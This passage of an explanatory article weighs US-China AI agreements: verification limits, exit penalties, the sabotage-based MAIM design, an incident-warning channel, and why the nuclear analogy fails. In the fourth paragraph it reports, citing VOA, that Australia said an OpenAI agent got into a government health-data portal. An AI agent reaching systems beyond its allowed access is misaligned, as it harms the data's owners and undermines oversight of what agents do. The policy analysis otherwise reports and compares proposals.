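Acts that leave traces would be the easiest to verify. Satellite images can show a large data center but not what its computers are doing. A rule about human control would also be hard to verify, because other governments cannot observe whether a person made a decision or only pressed a button. The incident channel needs less verification because a government that receives a warning can check it against activity on its own networks. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

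Leaving an agreement should have consequences, but the United States faced few at the time when it left the ABM Treaty. Notice gives the other side time to adjust, but AI task horizons would grow almost threefold during the six months' notice that treaty required. MAIM is the only one of the five designs with a heavy penalty built in, because a state that breaks away risks losing its AI project. The penalty lasts only as long as sabotage works, and it may fall on a government that has done nothing wrong. An agreement to share warnings about incidents would have almost no penalty for leaving, but governments would also have almost no reason to leave, since they gain very little by refusing to hear that a hospital's computers failed by accident.

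A list of forbidden acts, together with a channel for communicating about incidents, is the arrangement most likely to last. It would be modest, and the governments could keep racing to develop AI while observing it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses the race directly but depends on conditions, such as poor security at AI companies, that both governments have good reason to change.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

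Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems. When Bush promised Gorbachev to limit warheads, he commanded the people who had them. Triolo points out that before Washington and Beijing could warn each other about serious AI incidents, they would need domestic laws requiring their companies to report them. Companies can also cause an international incident without any government's knowledge. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health data. If this had happened to a Chinese portal during a tense month, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or American espionage.

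AI also has no equivalent of the warhead, which inspectors could count by opening a missile's nose cone. A model is a file, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Chips can be counted, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking them much as governments track uranium. But inspectors who counted the chips in a building would learn little about their use, and a tracking system run from Washington would miss the chips China makes for itself. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own.

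The hardest difference to negotiate around is that people want AI for ordinary purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union could have scrapped every missile with several warheads without harming any economy. A limit on large data centers would also limit medical research, software and much of business, which is one reason Trump promises not to let anyone "stifle" the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues would separate destabilizing projects from consumer services, but the same data center can switch between the two.

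Civilian use does give both governments something to lose from sabotage and accidents, which may help the narrower agreements. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two governments would need to settle beforehand who calls whom. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could also put their agreement on human control into writing.
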